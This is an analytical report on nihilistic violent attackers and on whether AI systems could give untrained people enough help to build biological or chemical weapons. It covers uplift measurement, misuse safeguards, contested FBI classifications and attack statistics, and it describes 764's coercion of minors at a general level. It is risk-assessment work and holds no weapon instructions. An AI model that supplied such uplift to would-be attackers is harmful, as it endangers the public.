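# Nihilistic Attackers and the Risk of AI-Enabled Mass Harm

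## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

A nihilistic attacker is someone with no political or religious aim who attacks people, or plots to, mainly out of hatred of humanity, emptiness or a wish for notoriety. School shootings and stabbings are the best-known cases. US prosecutors gave the wider phenomenon an official name in 2025, and researchers have argued since then about whether it is one phenomenon or several.

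Killing very large numbers of people takes both a motive and an ability. The skills needed to make a biological weapon belong mostly to trained specialists, who seldom want to kill strangers, and most people who do have that desire lack the skills. Dario Amodei, who runs the artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic, fears in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI systems will supply them. If they do, a handful of people with no cause to serve could kill on that scale.

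### The vocabulary of the risk

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the abbreviation for threats of mass harm from such materials or weapons. Its glossary describes a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin released deliberately to cause disease, death or incapacitation, and a chemical weapon as toxic chemicals used to cause harm or death. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The four types make very different demands on an attacker. A nuclear weapon, for example, requires fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI therefore builds its safeguards mainly against chemical and biological threats, and puts biology first because the harm could be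 greatest. Much of what AI developers write about "CBRN risk" is about biology.

A threat model is an explicit account of who might cause harm, why, how, and what obstacles they face. People need to know whom they are guarding against to choose security measures and judge whether they are adequate. For example, a shopkeeper worried about teenage shoplifters would buy different security from one worried about an armed gang.

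*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines misuse risks as those in which an AI system assists a human in causing harm. The paper separates the harm that would happen without AI from the harm that AI adds. Uplift is the corresponding idea for one person. It is how much using AI, rather than other sources such as the internet, increases that person's chance of completing a harmful task. Suppose that someone would succeed once in a thousand attempts with a search engine and three times in a thousand with an AI system. The AI has tripled the chance of success, but any given attempt will still almost certainly fail. People who quote only one of these facts can make the same result sound alarming or trivial.

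Researchers measure uplift by comparing how well volunteers with access to an AI system perform against a second group without it. The result depends on which tools the second group may use. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, so anything newer counts as uplift. Other analysts measure marginal risk, which is what a new model adds to the tools people can already use, including rival AI models. By that measure, the same model may add very little. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that uplift comparisons mislead when the parties use different baselines.

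In ordinary use, and in the chapters that follow, "novice" means a person without training in the relevant science. AI developers use other definitions. OpenAI's is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Zhang compared the wording of twelve developers' safety policies and found that Anthropic refers to people with undergraduate science degrees, Amazon to "a non-subject matter expert", and the Emirati company G42 to someone with only introductory biology. The differences matter here because many of the known offenders are children, and a trial that finds AI useful to a biology graduate does not show how useful it would be to a fifteen-year-old. The Polarization and Extremism Research and Innovation Lab (PERIL) at American University keeps a database of crimes linked to nihilistic violence. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) reports a juvenile perpetrator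 in about half of the incidents tied to either of the two online subcultures it studied.

Misuse safeguards are measures that keep an AI system from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers to detect and block hazardous questions and answers, and watch for suspicious use after release. Some reserve certain capabilities for users whose identity they have checked. None of these measures is reliable alone, so developers combine them. Most of them are lost with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The developer can no longer see what users do with the model or take it back. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule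 out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is a weaker result than finding that the models would help, and much of the later argument depends on the difference.

### Sorting attackers by motive

Ideological attackers kill to advance a cause. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent bombs for nearly two decades out of hostility to technological society. Attackers with a personal grievance target whoever they blame for an injury. *Killers without a cause* (Whoriskey, 2026) gives the example of a man who attacked a Manhattan office building in 2025 over the National Football League's handling of concussions. Some people kill for gain, as Jack Gilbert Graham did in 1955 when he blew up an airliner over Colorado to collect insurance on his mother's life. Psychotic attackers act on delusions or hallucinations. Herbert Mullin killed thirteen people in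 California in the early 1970s because he believed their deaths would prevent an earthquake.

The standard example of a nihilistic attacker is a 15-year-old girl who killed a teacher and a student at her school in Madison, Wisconsin, in December 2024 and then herself. She left a text that called humanity "filth". In Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an extremism research group, found no sign of a political motive in the text.

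Real cases rarely fit these categories neatly. According to federal court documents, a Wisconsin 17-year-old killed his parents in 2025 to get the money and freedom to assassinate the president. Prosecutors classified this as nihilism, although it was killing for gain to further a political plot. The ISD analysts object to that label because he wrote in his manifesto about saving the white race. The teenager who opened fire at a school in Antioch, Tennessee, in January 2025 used slurs against several races, including his own, wrote that he could not be a white supremacist, and dedicated his text to killing everyone he hated.

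In *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism*, Tibby (2026) studied people whom the New Zealand police had categorized as suspects without a settled ideology. They had no common motive and shared only their contact with extremist circles online. More than half left the category within twelve months as new details came in. A label from the first weeks of an investigation is therefore weak evidence of a suspect's motive.

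A rough test that still helps with mixed cases is whether the attacker would have thought the attack worthwhile even if it changed nothing in politics or society. PERIL bases its definition on a similar idea, counting people as nihilistic when they act whether or not they expect to help a movement bring about change. By this test, a killer who borrows swastikas, slogans and heroes from the far right can still be nihilistic if the borrowing is only decoration. Deciding whether it is takes judgement, and informed people disagree.

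### Three things "nihilism" can mean

In philosophy, nihilism is a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nihilism* distinguishes several versions. The most familiar, existential nihilism, holds that life has no intrinsic meaning or value. A person can believe this calmly, and the same entry describes a late twentieth-century "cheerful nihilism" whose adherents are untroubled by meaninglessness.

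The word can also name a mood. The philosophical paper *If Nothing Matters* opens with the experience of suddenly seeing the universe as empty of value and all striving as absurd. Scholars dispute whether Friedrich Nietzsche, the nineteenth-century philosopher most closely associated with nihilism, had a belief or a mood in mind. Creasy (2018), in *On the Problem of Affective Nihilism*, takes up the complaint that a purely intellectual reading misses the weariness Nietzsche so often describes. Paul Katsafanas, reviewing Creasy's later book *The Problem of Affective Nihilism in Nietzsche*, adds the possibility of a person who has plenty of ordinary wants, such as comfort and diversion, but nothing to be devoted to or strive for. Someone can be in that state without holding any theory about value.

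The encyclopedia uses "political nihilism" for the belief that the existing order must be destroyed before anything can improve. The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin expressed a similar hope in 1842, when he wrote that "the passion for destruction is also a creative passion". Police today are worried about violence without that hope. *The gamification of violence* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Belgium's threat-assessment body describes a mixture of misanthropy and emptiness in which violence serves no purpose beyond itself.

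None of the three entails the others. The belief that nothing has value gives no more reason to kill than to do anything else, since a massacre would have no value either. Most people who feel empty hurt nobody. A person can also hate humanity and still believe firmly in right and wrong, as anyone who calls other people filth must. Albert Camus argued in *The Rebel* (1951) that the collapse of all values often ends in hatred and killing, but this is a philosopher's diagnosis of an age and can't be used to predict which individuals will act. Clifford (2026) observes in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing* that the groups officials call nihilistic more often call themselves misanthropic.

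### Can a nihilist be looking for meaning?

Clifford, a threat analyst, thinks the official label, nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), contradicts itself, because extremists by definition pursue political or social goals and nihilists think there is no purpose to pursue. This objection has some force against the label, which US law enforcement applies to violence driven by hatred of society and a wish for its collapse. It has much less force against the idea of an attacker with private goals. By Clifford's own account, members of 764, an online network that coerces minors and rewards violence with status, want standing in the group, sexual gratification and violence itself. People can pursue these goals without holding any theory of value.

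A meaning-seeking nihilist is a nihilistic attacker for whom violence is a way to gain the purpose or importance that life seems to lack. The term makes sense when the nihilism is a mood, because a person who feels insignificant may want significance all the more, as a hungry person wants food. It would be a contradiction if it described someone who sincerely believed both that nothing could ever matter and that a killing would matter.

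Yeo (2026), in *Beyond the salad bar*, uses youth cases from Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines to describe how this might happen. A young person, often after bullying or romantic rejection, feels they have lost importance and wants to matter again. Online communities then present violence as the way to regain that importance. The young person chooses bits of ideology only afterwards, whether Islamist, far-right or anything else available, to justify an attack that already appealed to them. Peden, in *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism*, describes the emotional logic as the idea that if nothing matters, destruction may at least impose a meaning.

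Yeo's sequence is coherent, which is enough to answer the charge of contradiction, but that doesn't show that it is true of many attackers. He has only a few cases, and anyone who works backwards from an attack or an arrest looking for humiliation will tend to find it, because humiliation is common even among teenagers who never hurt anyone. Some attackers may simply want excitement, or to die. Meaning-seeking is best treated as one of several hypotheses about motive.

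### Why a defender should care about motive

AI developers mostly describe potential attackers by their skill and resources. Zhang proposes a fuller scheme of six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang set out to classify capacities, so the scheme doesn't include motive. That is reasonable for testing a model, but it leaves out much of what determines whether a capable person ever attempts an attack.

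Motive affects the choice of weapon. The Madison attacker recorded herself promising that viewers would see her on the news. Someone who wants publicity has reason to prefer an attack that is sudden, visible and clearly her own. Amodei grants that a biological attack might not appeal much to people with military-style fantasies, and adds that it could infect the attacker and would be hard to aim.

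The danger of infection, however, deters only those who want to live. Peden notes that nihilistic attackers often regard their own deaths as unimportant or even desirable. Neither a weapon's danger to its user nor the threat of prison deters such a person. Measures that rely on fear of the consequences therefore lose most of their effect, though measures that stop the attempt itself still work.

Patience is harder to judge. Zhang sorts attackers by how long they will keep at a task, from less than a day to more than six months. Not all disturbed loners belong at the impulsive end. The Madison attacker bought her gun three months before the shooting and built a cardboard model of the school. But persistence in preparing for a shooting, where progress is steady and visible, is poor evidence that someone would persist through the repeated failures of technical work.

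Targets also vary with motive. Schools were the target in 64% of the incidents that PERIL links to the True Crime Community, the online fan circles around mass killers, and in 18% of those linked to gore videos. Part of that gap reflects the type of crime, since the gore-linked incidents include many cases of online sexual extortion. But among only the violent plots and attacks in PERIL's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation*, schools were still the target in 67% of cases in the United States and 72% elsewhere. An attacker fixed on one building has little use for a weapon that spreads without regard to place, though that spread might attract someone who hates everybody.

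The last difference is that people who want an audience have a reason to disclose their violent intent to others before an attack, which is called leakage. The Madison attacker exchanged messages with a man in Florida about going down together. Of the plots and attacks in PERIL's data, 49% ended before anyone carried them out, though the figure does not separate out those that ended because somebody talked. An official response can also reward people who want an audience. Clifford has seen people tied to 764 boast that the authorities now rank them with the Islamic State.

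### The questions that follow

The worry holds only if five things are all true. Attackers without an ideology have to be a real group, not just cases that investigators failed to explain. They have to want something that mass killing could provide, whether meaning, fame, relief from boredom or death. Some of them have to want specifically a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, because expert help with a pathogen is no use to someone content with a knife. AI has to give someone with no training enough help to overcome the practical obstacles. Finally, the attacker has to get past the AI system's safeguards and the relatives, teachers and police who might notice something wrong.

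The danger could be real even if affluence does not produce more such people. But if comfort and security leave more people with nothing to strive for, and a small, steady fraction of them turn violent, the number of potential attackers would grow as countries became richer.

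## Are there really attackers without an ideology, and how many?

Some attackers have no political aim. In 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Finland livestreamed himself stabbing girls at his school. In a manifesto he apparently wrote, he said he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". ISD's analysts, writing in Just Security, found no political rationale in the manifesto or in news coverage of the attack. A 17-year-old who stabbed several young girls at a dance class in Southport, England, in July 2024 also seems to have had no motive beyond a fixation on violence.

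Few analysts deny that attackers without an ideology exist. Analysts disagree about whether these attackers have enough in common to count as one type, and whether the name US officials chose fits them.

### The FBI's definition

FBI agents began using the term "nihilistic violent extremist" in court documents in March 2025. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that one of the first such documents was a search warrant application in the case of the Wisconsin 17-year-old who killed his parents and planned to assassinate the president (Sherman, 2025).

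Under the FBI's definition, nihilistic extremists commit crimes "in furtherance of political, social, or religious goals", and those goals must come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to collapse it through indiscriminate chaos. The two parts of the definition are hard to reconcile, since someone who attacks out of hatred for everyone usually has no political goal.

The FBI probably included goals in its definition of NVE so that the category would fit within domestic violent extremism. Clifford points out that officials treat NVE as a subset of domestic violent extremism, which by definition involves political or social goals.

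The ISD analysts accept that officials must work within their existing legal authority, but they object to every part of the definition. Requiring an ideological goal excludes most of the violence they call nihilistic. Hatred of society is common among extremists of all kinds. White supremacists, for example, hate it for being multicultural, and jihadists hate it for tolerating other religions. Many ideological movements also seek collapse through accelerationism, the strategy of using violence to hasten the breakdown of the existing order. Read literally, the definition includes many neo-Nazis but not the Finnish teenager.

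### The case for the category

Defenders of the label argue that investigators had been seeing this pattern for years before it had a name. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, told senators about suspects with a "salad bar of ideologies" whose real interest was the violence. Prevent, Britain's terrorism-prevention programme, created a category for vulnerable people with no ideology. According to Just Security's *Nihilistic Violent Extremism*, a May 2025 defence of the term, that category was the programme's largest in the year to March 2024. Its size is weaker evidence than it seems, because the category also includes people who posed no terrorism risk.

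The same article argues that a shared term helps offices coordinate, which is hard when they use different words for the same kind of case.

Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, offers a more ambitious defence of the NVE label. He thinks critics err in treating NVE as a replacement for white supremacist terrorism. He thinks it more closely resembles school shootings and violence by incels, men who turn sexual frustration into hatred of women. All three kinds of attacker tend to be young and suicidal, mix ideologies inconsistently and target schools. Officials used to dismiss much of this violence as meaningless, and Ware sees the label as an attempt to treat it as an organized and lasting threat. He is less sure that the attempt is wise, and concedes that if personal motives are enough for an attack to qualify, it is doubtful whether "terrorism" is the right word.

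Defenders of the idea disagree about what counts as a clear case. Ware calls the 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs perhaps the purest nihilistic attack so far, but the ISD analysts exclude it because the bomber believed he was preventing future suffering and despised nihilists.

### The case against it

Clifford's main objection, beyond the contradiction in the name, is that officials treat different types of offender as one. Officials have applied the label to neo-Nazi accelerationists, extortionists, hackers, people who make hoax emergency calls, producers of child abuse material and mass shooters. Clifford sees nothing that unites these people except that they use the same online spaces and do serious harm.

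Defenders can reply that many of these attackers also earn status the same way, by doing harm and showing it to others. This is a good answer for 764 and for much of the True Crime Community, but it doesn't obviously work for a hacker who wants money.

Another objection is that the label hides neo-Nazi content. No Lives Matter, which officials class as nihilistic, publicly broke with 764 in 2024 because it thought 764 was too interested in Satanism and paedophilia and not committed enough to neo-Nazi accelerationism. Clifford would class No Lives Matter as racially motivated extremism, along with Maniac Murder Cult, a group also linked to a ricin case. His example of the confusion is the May 2026 shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego. CBS News reported that the attackers' motive was what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremism. But their apparent 75-page manifesto mentions nihilism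 only once, as something to fight, and repeatedly identifies its writers as neo-Nazi accelerationists.

The San Diego case is strong evidence that people misapply the label, but it doesn't show that the label has no correct uses. The ISD analysts also complain about misapplied cases, yet they think nihilistic violence is real and that overuse of the official term has led some experts to dismiss the idea too quickly. They argue that some members of 764 are neo-Nazis, but that genuine ideological discussion in the group is rare and most members treat violence as entertainment.

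The last charge is that the label serves a political purpose. Ken Klippenstein, the journalist who first reported the term, argued that the government invented it to replace the Biden administration's focus on anti-government extremism and to draw attention away from white supremacists and supporters of President Trump. Events at the FBI made this easier to believe. A senator objected, in a letter the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) published that April, that the bureau had reportedly moved staff out of the section supporting domestic terrorism investigations and was considering closing it. International Business Times UK's *Kash Patel Faces Losing His Third FBI Deputy* (2026) reported that an official had declined to name any right-wing terror group.

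The defenders answer that the pattern is older than the administration. NCITE (2025), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security, did a preliminary review of federal cases and found more than two dozen arrests over several years that fitted the new category. This shows that officials didn't invent the cases, but not that they sort them fairly, as the Just Security defence acknowledges. When the Justice Department announced the arrest of two 764 leaders in April 2025, it mentioned the network's wish to bring down the US government but not its neo-Nazi leanings. NCITE's review is open to the same criticism, since the first case it describes is the Wisconsin teenager who wanted to save the white race.

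How researchers classify attacks can change which threat looks deadliest. The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, linked every extremist killing it identified in the United States in 2024 to right-wing extremists. ISD found that nihilistic attackers killed twice as many people that year as ideological attackers did. Both findings can be true only if the League classified the nihilistic killings as right-wing or did not count them as extremist.

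### How 764 and the True Crime Community reward violence

Bradley Cadenhead, a 15-year-old in Texas, founded the 764 network in January 2021 and named it after part of his zip code. Members befriend children online, obtain intimate images from them and use the images to force them into further sexual acts or self-harm. NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) reports that members gain status from the material they extract, and that applicants often have to show they have committed crimes before entering the higher-level channels. The network survived Cadenhead's arrest in August 2021 by splitting into subgroups.

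For its first four years, 764 harmed people in the United States almost entirely through coercion. ISD knew of no US-based member linked to an attack or a foiled plot before May 2025. That month police arrested a 14-year-old from Oregon who had allegedly told 764 members about his plan to attack a shopping mall. Later that year police arrested a 12-year-old in Wisconsin over a series of arsons that he believed would get him into No Lives Matter. Status may not be the only motive, and some of those who commit violence for 764 may also be its victims. According to Ware, an FBI agent said the Oregon boy felt trapped in the chatrooms and feared violence against his family if he left.

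The True Crime Community, by contrast, has no leaders, entrance test or membership list. Most people who enjoy true-crime material are harmless, but a dangerous fringe studies mass killers in detail and admires them. Attackers can expect the reward of becoming one of the killers whom other fans discuss, even if they die. After the Madison shooting, fans went through what the attacker had left online. Eight months later, an attacker fired on children at Mass in the Annunciation Catholic Church in Minneapolis, using guns and gear marked with the names of earlier attacks. NCITE found a reference to the Madison school among them.

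*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, by Zoschak and Keneally of ISD (2026), has the best figures on how many attackers had real ties to either network. It covers 92 people who carried out or allegedly planned violence in 2025. Zoschak and Keneally could connect only 12 of them to a specific group of any kind, and only three to 764. The True Crime Community accounts for more, with five attacks and seven foiled plots.

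A tie to the True Crime Community is looser than a tie to 764 and can mean anything from an account on a forum to years of close involvement. Researchers also look for these ties after an attack or arrest, when they already know whose accounts to search. They have not done a comparable search of teenagers who follow the same forums and never hurt anyone, so the twelve incidents do not show how far the community causes violence and how far it attracts people who were already drawn to violence.

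### What ISD counted in 2025

Zoschak and Keneally found 74 incidents in the United States in 2025, made up of 39 attacks and 35 plots. Their team monitored online communities and searched news reports and court documents for premeditated violence with signs of extremism, online radicalization or a grievance against a group. They counted a case as a plot only if the suspect had gone beyond threats and taken some practical step, such as obtaining a weapon.

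The team then coded each incident by motive:

| Motive | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Unknown or unclear | 32 |
| Nihilism or misanthropy | 16 |
| Personal or single-issue grievance | 7 |
| Militant Islamism | 6 |
| Anti-government | 3 |
| White supremacy | 3 |
| Israel–Palestine conflict | 3 |
| Four other motives, one incident each | 4 |

Nihilism was the most common motive ISD could identify, but not the deadliest. Nihilistic attackers killed six people by ISD's count, while a single Islamic State supporter killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day. ISD also judged the ideological attackers significantly more sophisticated.

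The count depends on ISD's rule of classifying an attack by what the attacker hoped to achieve, so extremist symbols and reading material alone don't decide the category. The teenagers who attacked schools in Antioch, Tennessee, and Evergreen, Colorado, both engaged with neo-Nazi ideas, but ISD coded them as nihilistic because neither attack aimed to advance white supremacy. A critic could reclassify both as white supremacist, which would leave 14 nihilistic incidents and five white supremacist ones, and nihilism would still be the largest category. The count helps test the charge that the category exists only to hide the far right, because ISD works outside government and rejects the FBI's definition.

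The 32 unclear cases are a bigger problem. In some, the public record contained too little information. In others, the suspect's beliefs were inconsistent or incomprehensible, often alongside severe mental illness. Adding these cases to the nihilistic total would be a mistake, because a suspect whose motive is unclear may still have had one.

It is also hard to say whether nihilistic violence is growing. ISD's count rose from at least eight incidents in 2024 to 16, but some of the increase may come from a better system for finding incidents that ISD introduced in January 2025. Zoschak and Keneally think a tighter definition probably cancelled out this effect, since they stopped counting unplanned violence such as a shooting during a traffic stop. That may be true of the overall total, but it is less convincing for nihilistic cases, because most are planned attacks on schools, which the new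 exclusion doesn't affect. The 2024 figure also covered "mass violence", which may not match the later definition.

Deaths, however, fell from 12 in 2024 to six in 2025. ISD found no change in tactics or targets to explain the fall, and a single shooting could account for a difference this small. The figures are also unreliable. ISD reports 50 deaths from all motives in 2025 and calls this an increase of 316%, which implies a total of 12 for 2024. The 12 deaths above would account for that whole total, but ISD's analysts had also reported ideological killings that year. The six deaths in 2025 are hard to trace too. NCITE lists two children killed in Minneapolis, and Ware describes one classmate killed in Antioch and no victims killed in Evergreen. ISD says it excludes dead attackers, but the total of six may include some.

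### What prosecutors have charged

NCITE's later review covers a different group of people. By 20 December 2025 it had found 33 people whom US prosecutors had publicly charged over activity in 764 or two earlier groups, CVLT and Greggy's Cult. Federal prosecutors had charged 31 of them, and the other two, Cadenhead and the Oregon 14-year-old, faced state charges. All 31 federal defendants were male. Twenty-two had specific links to 764, and 82% of those were under 25 when arrested.

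The federal defendants faced 157 counts, of which 59% concerned child sexual abuse material and 19% the coercion or sexual exploitation of a minor. Only one defendant faced a charge of conspiring to support terrorists, and a few others faced charges related to murder plots.

This seems to support Clifford, who wants officials to treat 764 as a child exploitation network and stop calling it extremist, but the charges are an imperfect guide to motive. Prosecutors choose offences they can prove that carry long sentences, and possession of illegal images is much easier to prove than hatred of society. The United States also hasn't designated 764 a terrorist organization, which limits the charges available. Canada designated it in December 2025, so its prosecutors have more options.

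More than half of all federal indictments of 764 members came in 2025. That increase partly reflects what investigators were looking for, since the defendants from the two earlier groups were first indicted federally that year, for activity mostly between 2019 and 2021.

The review contains little about mass killing and leaves out the True Crime Community, which accounts for 12 of the 16 incidents that ISD coded as nihilistic. Most of the review's 33 defendants are accused of sexually exploiting children, so 33 is a poor estimate of the number of nihilistic attackers.

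### What the FBI's numbers mean

The largest figures in circulation come from the FBI, and they describe several different things.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | about 2,700 | all domestic terrorism investigations |
| August 2025 | more than 250 | open NVE investigations |
| September 2025 | 1,700 | all domestic terrorism investigations |
| December 2025 | more than 350 | investigations connected to 764 and other NVE groups |
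| November 2026 | more than 1,474 | pending NVE cases |

The figure of 1,700 has caused the most confusion. Kash Patel, the FBI director, gave it to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 September 2025. *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025) quotes him as describing all domestic terrorism investigations, "a large chunk" of which involved NVE. He did not say how large, but the 250 open NVE cases that the FBI had announced by August suggest about 15%. *Statement of Kash Patel* (Patel, 2025), his written testimony for the hearing, mentions neither the 1,700 nor NVE, so the claim rests on his spoken remarks.

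Patel also mentioned a 300% increase in cases opened compared with the same point in the previous year. The Washington Times (2025) combined the two figures, describing 1,700 investigations, particularly into nihilistic extremists, as a 300% rise. That can't be right, because it would mean the FBI had only about 425 domestic terrorism investigations a year earlier, and *Statement of Christopher A. Wray* (Wray, 2023) had given a total of about 2,700. The total had fallen even though the FBI was opening new cases faster.

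Christopher Raia, the FBI's deputy director, gave the newest figure on 18 November 2026 at the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Worldwide Threats to the Homeland* hearing. According to IANS's news report *US* (2026), he said the bureau had more than 1,474 pending NVE cases, up about 85% during the year. He also named racially motivated extremists among the main domestic threats, so the new label has not replaced the old one.

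An 85% rise to 1,474 implies a starting point of about 800, more than twice the figure for December 2025. The FBI may have changed what it counts, or the percentage may refer to something other than pending cases. Either way, the figures do not form a consistent series. The FBI has also set up a dedicated unit for these cases, and more investigators will open more investigations even if the number of offenders stays the same.

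An investigation also does not mean there was an attack. The FBI cautions that some participants in these networks have no nihilistic motive. Most of the 1,474 cases may well concern people who would never try to kill a stranger, although nobody has published a breakdown.

### A likely range

ISD's data allow a rough estimate for the United States in 2025. Of the 16 nihilistic incidents, 13 remain if a sceptic excludes Antioch, Evergreen and a livestreamed stabbing in California, the last because the attacker belonged to No Lives Matter, which Clifford regards as neo-Nazi.

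At the other end, some of the 32 unclear cases must belong in the category, and their targets help estimate how many. Many of these cases involved police officers or public officials, whom nihilistic attackers rarely chose. ISD found 22 incidents in which the attacker did not pick victims for any particular characteristic, and attributed at least 73% of them, or 16, to nihilistic attackers. That leaves at most six other indiscriminate incidents. Counting all six as nihilistic brings the total to 22.

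So the likely range is about 13 to 22 known attacks and serious plots in a year. Even the top figure is only one incident for roughly every 15 million Americans, and it is well below the nearly weekly rate that the ISD analysts mentioned earlier. If every unclear case were nihilistic, the total would reach 48, but the data contain no evidence of that.

The true number of plots is probably higher than the known number. ISD set aside an estimated 100 to 500 school threats because it had too little information to judge the motive or, in many cases, whether there was a real plan. If only one in ten was a serious nihilistic plot, that would add 10 to 50 incidents and could more than triple the total.

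There is no comparable count outside the United States. NCITE has identified several dozen cases overseas. GNET's *Posts tagged with ‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’*, a list of case studies from a research network on extremism and technology, includes 2026 attacks in Italy, Sweden, Germany and the Philippines. These are examples that researchers happened to write about, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate.

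No source measures how many people share these attackers' wishes but never act on them. Many people with these wishes could already carry out a shooting or a stabbing, so the number of such attacks is some evidence of how many are willing to commit one. It is much weaker evidence of how many would attempt something currently beyond their ability.

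## What do they want: meaning, fame, relief from boredom, or death?

The attackers whom ISD coded as nihilistic were not trying to advance a cause. Researchers have gathered evidence for four other things such attackers might want: to feel that they matter, to become famous, to relieve boredom, or to die. Almost all of this evidence comes from political extremists, mass shooters of every kind, and bored laboratory volunteers, rather than from nihilistic attackers specifically. Some of it applies to nihilistic attackers better than the rest.

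### Meaning

The best-developed account is significance quest theory, which the psychologist Arie Kruglanski has built up since 2009. *Significance-Quest Theory* (Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues, 2022) sets it out at length. The theory explains violent extremism by a need, a narrative and a network. The need is to matter and be respected by others, and it becomes pressing after rejection, failure or humiliation. The narrative presents violence as a way to matter, usually by describing a cause worth killing for. The network consists of trusted friends and relatives who accept the narrative and, in the words of *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, "bestow significance on individuals who implement its dictates".

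In *Quest for Significance and Violent Extremism*, Jasko, LaFree and Kruglanski (2016) tested the theory on 1,496 political extremists in the United States. About 62% had been violent. The rest had done things like launder money or cheat on taxes for their cause. The researchers searched court records and press reports for signs that each person had lost significance. They built one scale for failure at work, based on unemployment, patchy job histories and low social class, and another for trouble with partners and friends.

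Both scales predicted violence. Extremists at the top of the work scale had 4.3 times the odds of violence of those at the bottom, with a plausible range from 1.9 to 10. Trouble with both partners and friends multiplied the odds by about 2.5. An extremist with none of these losses had roughly a 48% chance of having been violent, and the worst work record alone raised that to about 80%.

Jasko and colleagues had to estimate much of the data behind these figures statistically, because they had no information on employment for 57% of the sample and none on romantic trouble for 76%. They found the same pattern when they treated every gap as a "no", which is somewhat reassuring. But reporters probably dig harder into the private life of a bomber than of a tax cheat, and this alone could make violent people look more troubled. The researchers also concede that failure and rejection may simply weaken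 a person's reasons for obeying the rules, without any quest for significance.

Everyone in the sample had an ideology, so the study cannot show what happens without one. Jasko and colleagues regard a violence-justifying ideology as critical, because the need by itself can lead to almost any behavior. They cite an experiment in which supporters of a peace movement gave it more money when they were unsure that it accepted them. In their own sample, extremists who had been expelled from a group were slightly less violent than the others, contrary to the prediction, though the difference could be due to chance. They suggest, after the fact, that expulsion cuts people off from the ideology and from anyone who would applaud the violence. If that is right, a humiliated person with no such ideology should seldom become an attacker.

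The theory still applies to nihilistic attackers if the narrative does not have to be political. In *We Study Mass Shooters. Something Terrifying Is Happening Online*, a March 2026 essay for The New York Times, the criminologists Densley and Peterson think the True Crime Community supplies such a narrative. Its members tell an unhappy teenager that other people felt the same way and acted on it, and that everyone remembers them. Like an ideology, this story presents an act as a way to earn other people's regard.

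That account is persuasive for attackers steeped in the community, but it makes the theory harder to test because almost anything an attacker has read could count as a narrative. A fair test would again need the missing data on members who never hurt anyone, to see whether the violent members had lost more.

### Fame

Adam Lankford, a criminologist at the University of Alabama, has done the most work on killing for fame. In his account, these killers feel ignored or mistreated and have no talent that would make them famous. They notice that anyone who murders enough strangers gets on the news. Many already intend to die, so fame after death would satisfy them.

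*Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters* (Lankford, 2016) counts an attacker as fame-seeking only if he or she had said or written something that revealed a desire for fame. A suicide note, a theatrical attack or a biographer's opinion was not enough. The paper identifies 24 such attackers between 1966 and 2015, 18 of them in the United States, and compares those 18 with 201 other American shooters. The fame-seekers were younger (20 on average, compared with 35) and killed more people (7.2 on average, compared with 3.0).

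The gap in deaths is probably overstated. Lankford used every case for which he could find a revealing statement, and journalists are more likely to publish the writings of someone who killed many people. A fame-seeker who killed nobody may have left a note that stayed in a police file. His strict rule also let in some doubtful cases, including a 1997 school shooter who wrote that his attack "was not a cry for attention".

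Other researchers have produced very different figures for how common the motive is. PsyPost's *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* (2019) describes a project that identified 45 fame-seekers and 263 other mass shooters. *The psychological and behavioral effects of social isolation on mass shooters* (Lankford and Silva, 2025) uses a database of attackers who each killed at least four people in public. *Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) covers only attacks with eight or more deaths.

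| Study | Cases | Share seeking fame |
|---|---|---|
| Lankford | 219 US shooters, 1966–2015 | 8% |
| PsyPost | 308 mass shooters | 15% |
| Lankford and Silva | 123 US public mass shooters, 2000–2024 | 26% |
| Lankford and Silver | 16 US attacks with eight or more deaths, 1966–2009 | 25% |
| Lankford and Silver | 18 US attacks with eight or more deaths, 2010–2019 | 56% |

The 56% comes from a looser definition. Lankford and Silver counted attackers who wanted attention as well as those who wanted fame, and accepted a public statement about the attack as proof, so a white supremacist who posts a tract online qualifies. In absolute numbers, the rise from 25% was from four attacks to ten, in a period when posting a statement became much easier. Lankford and Silver reply that earlier killers could leave letters, and that investigators searched just as hard in those cases. But a letter reached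 the public only if somebody chose to print it. The figure of about one in four is the most useful for recent attackers, though it also depends on what they revealed.

Fame-seekers may also be more patient than people assume. At least 44% of the attackers in Lankford and Silver's high-fatality cases had planned for more than a year, compared with 9% of active shooters generally. Planning time here starts at the attacker's first known interest in a mass killing, so it may include daydreaming.

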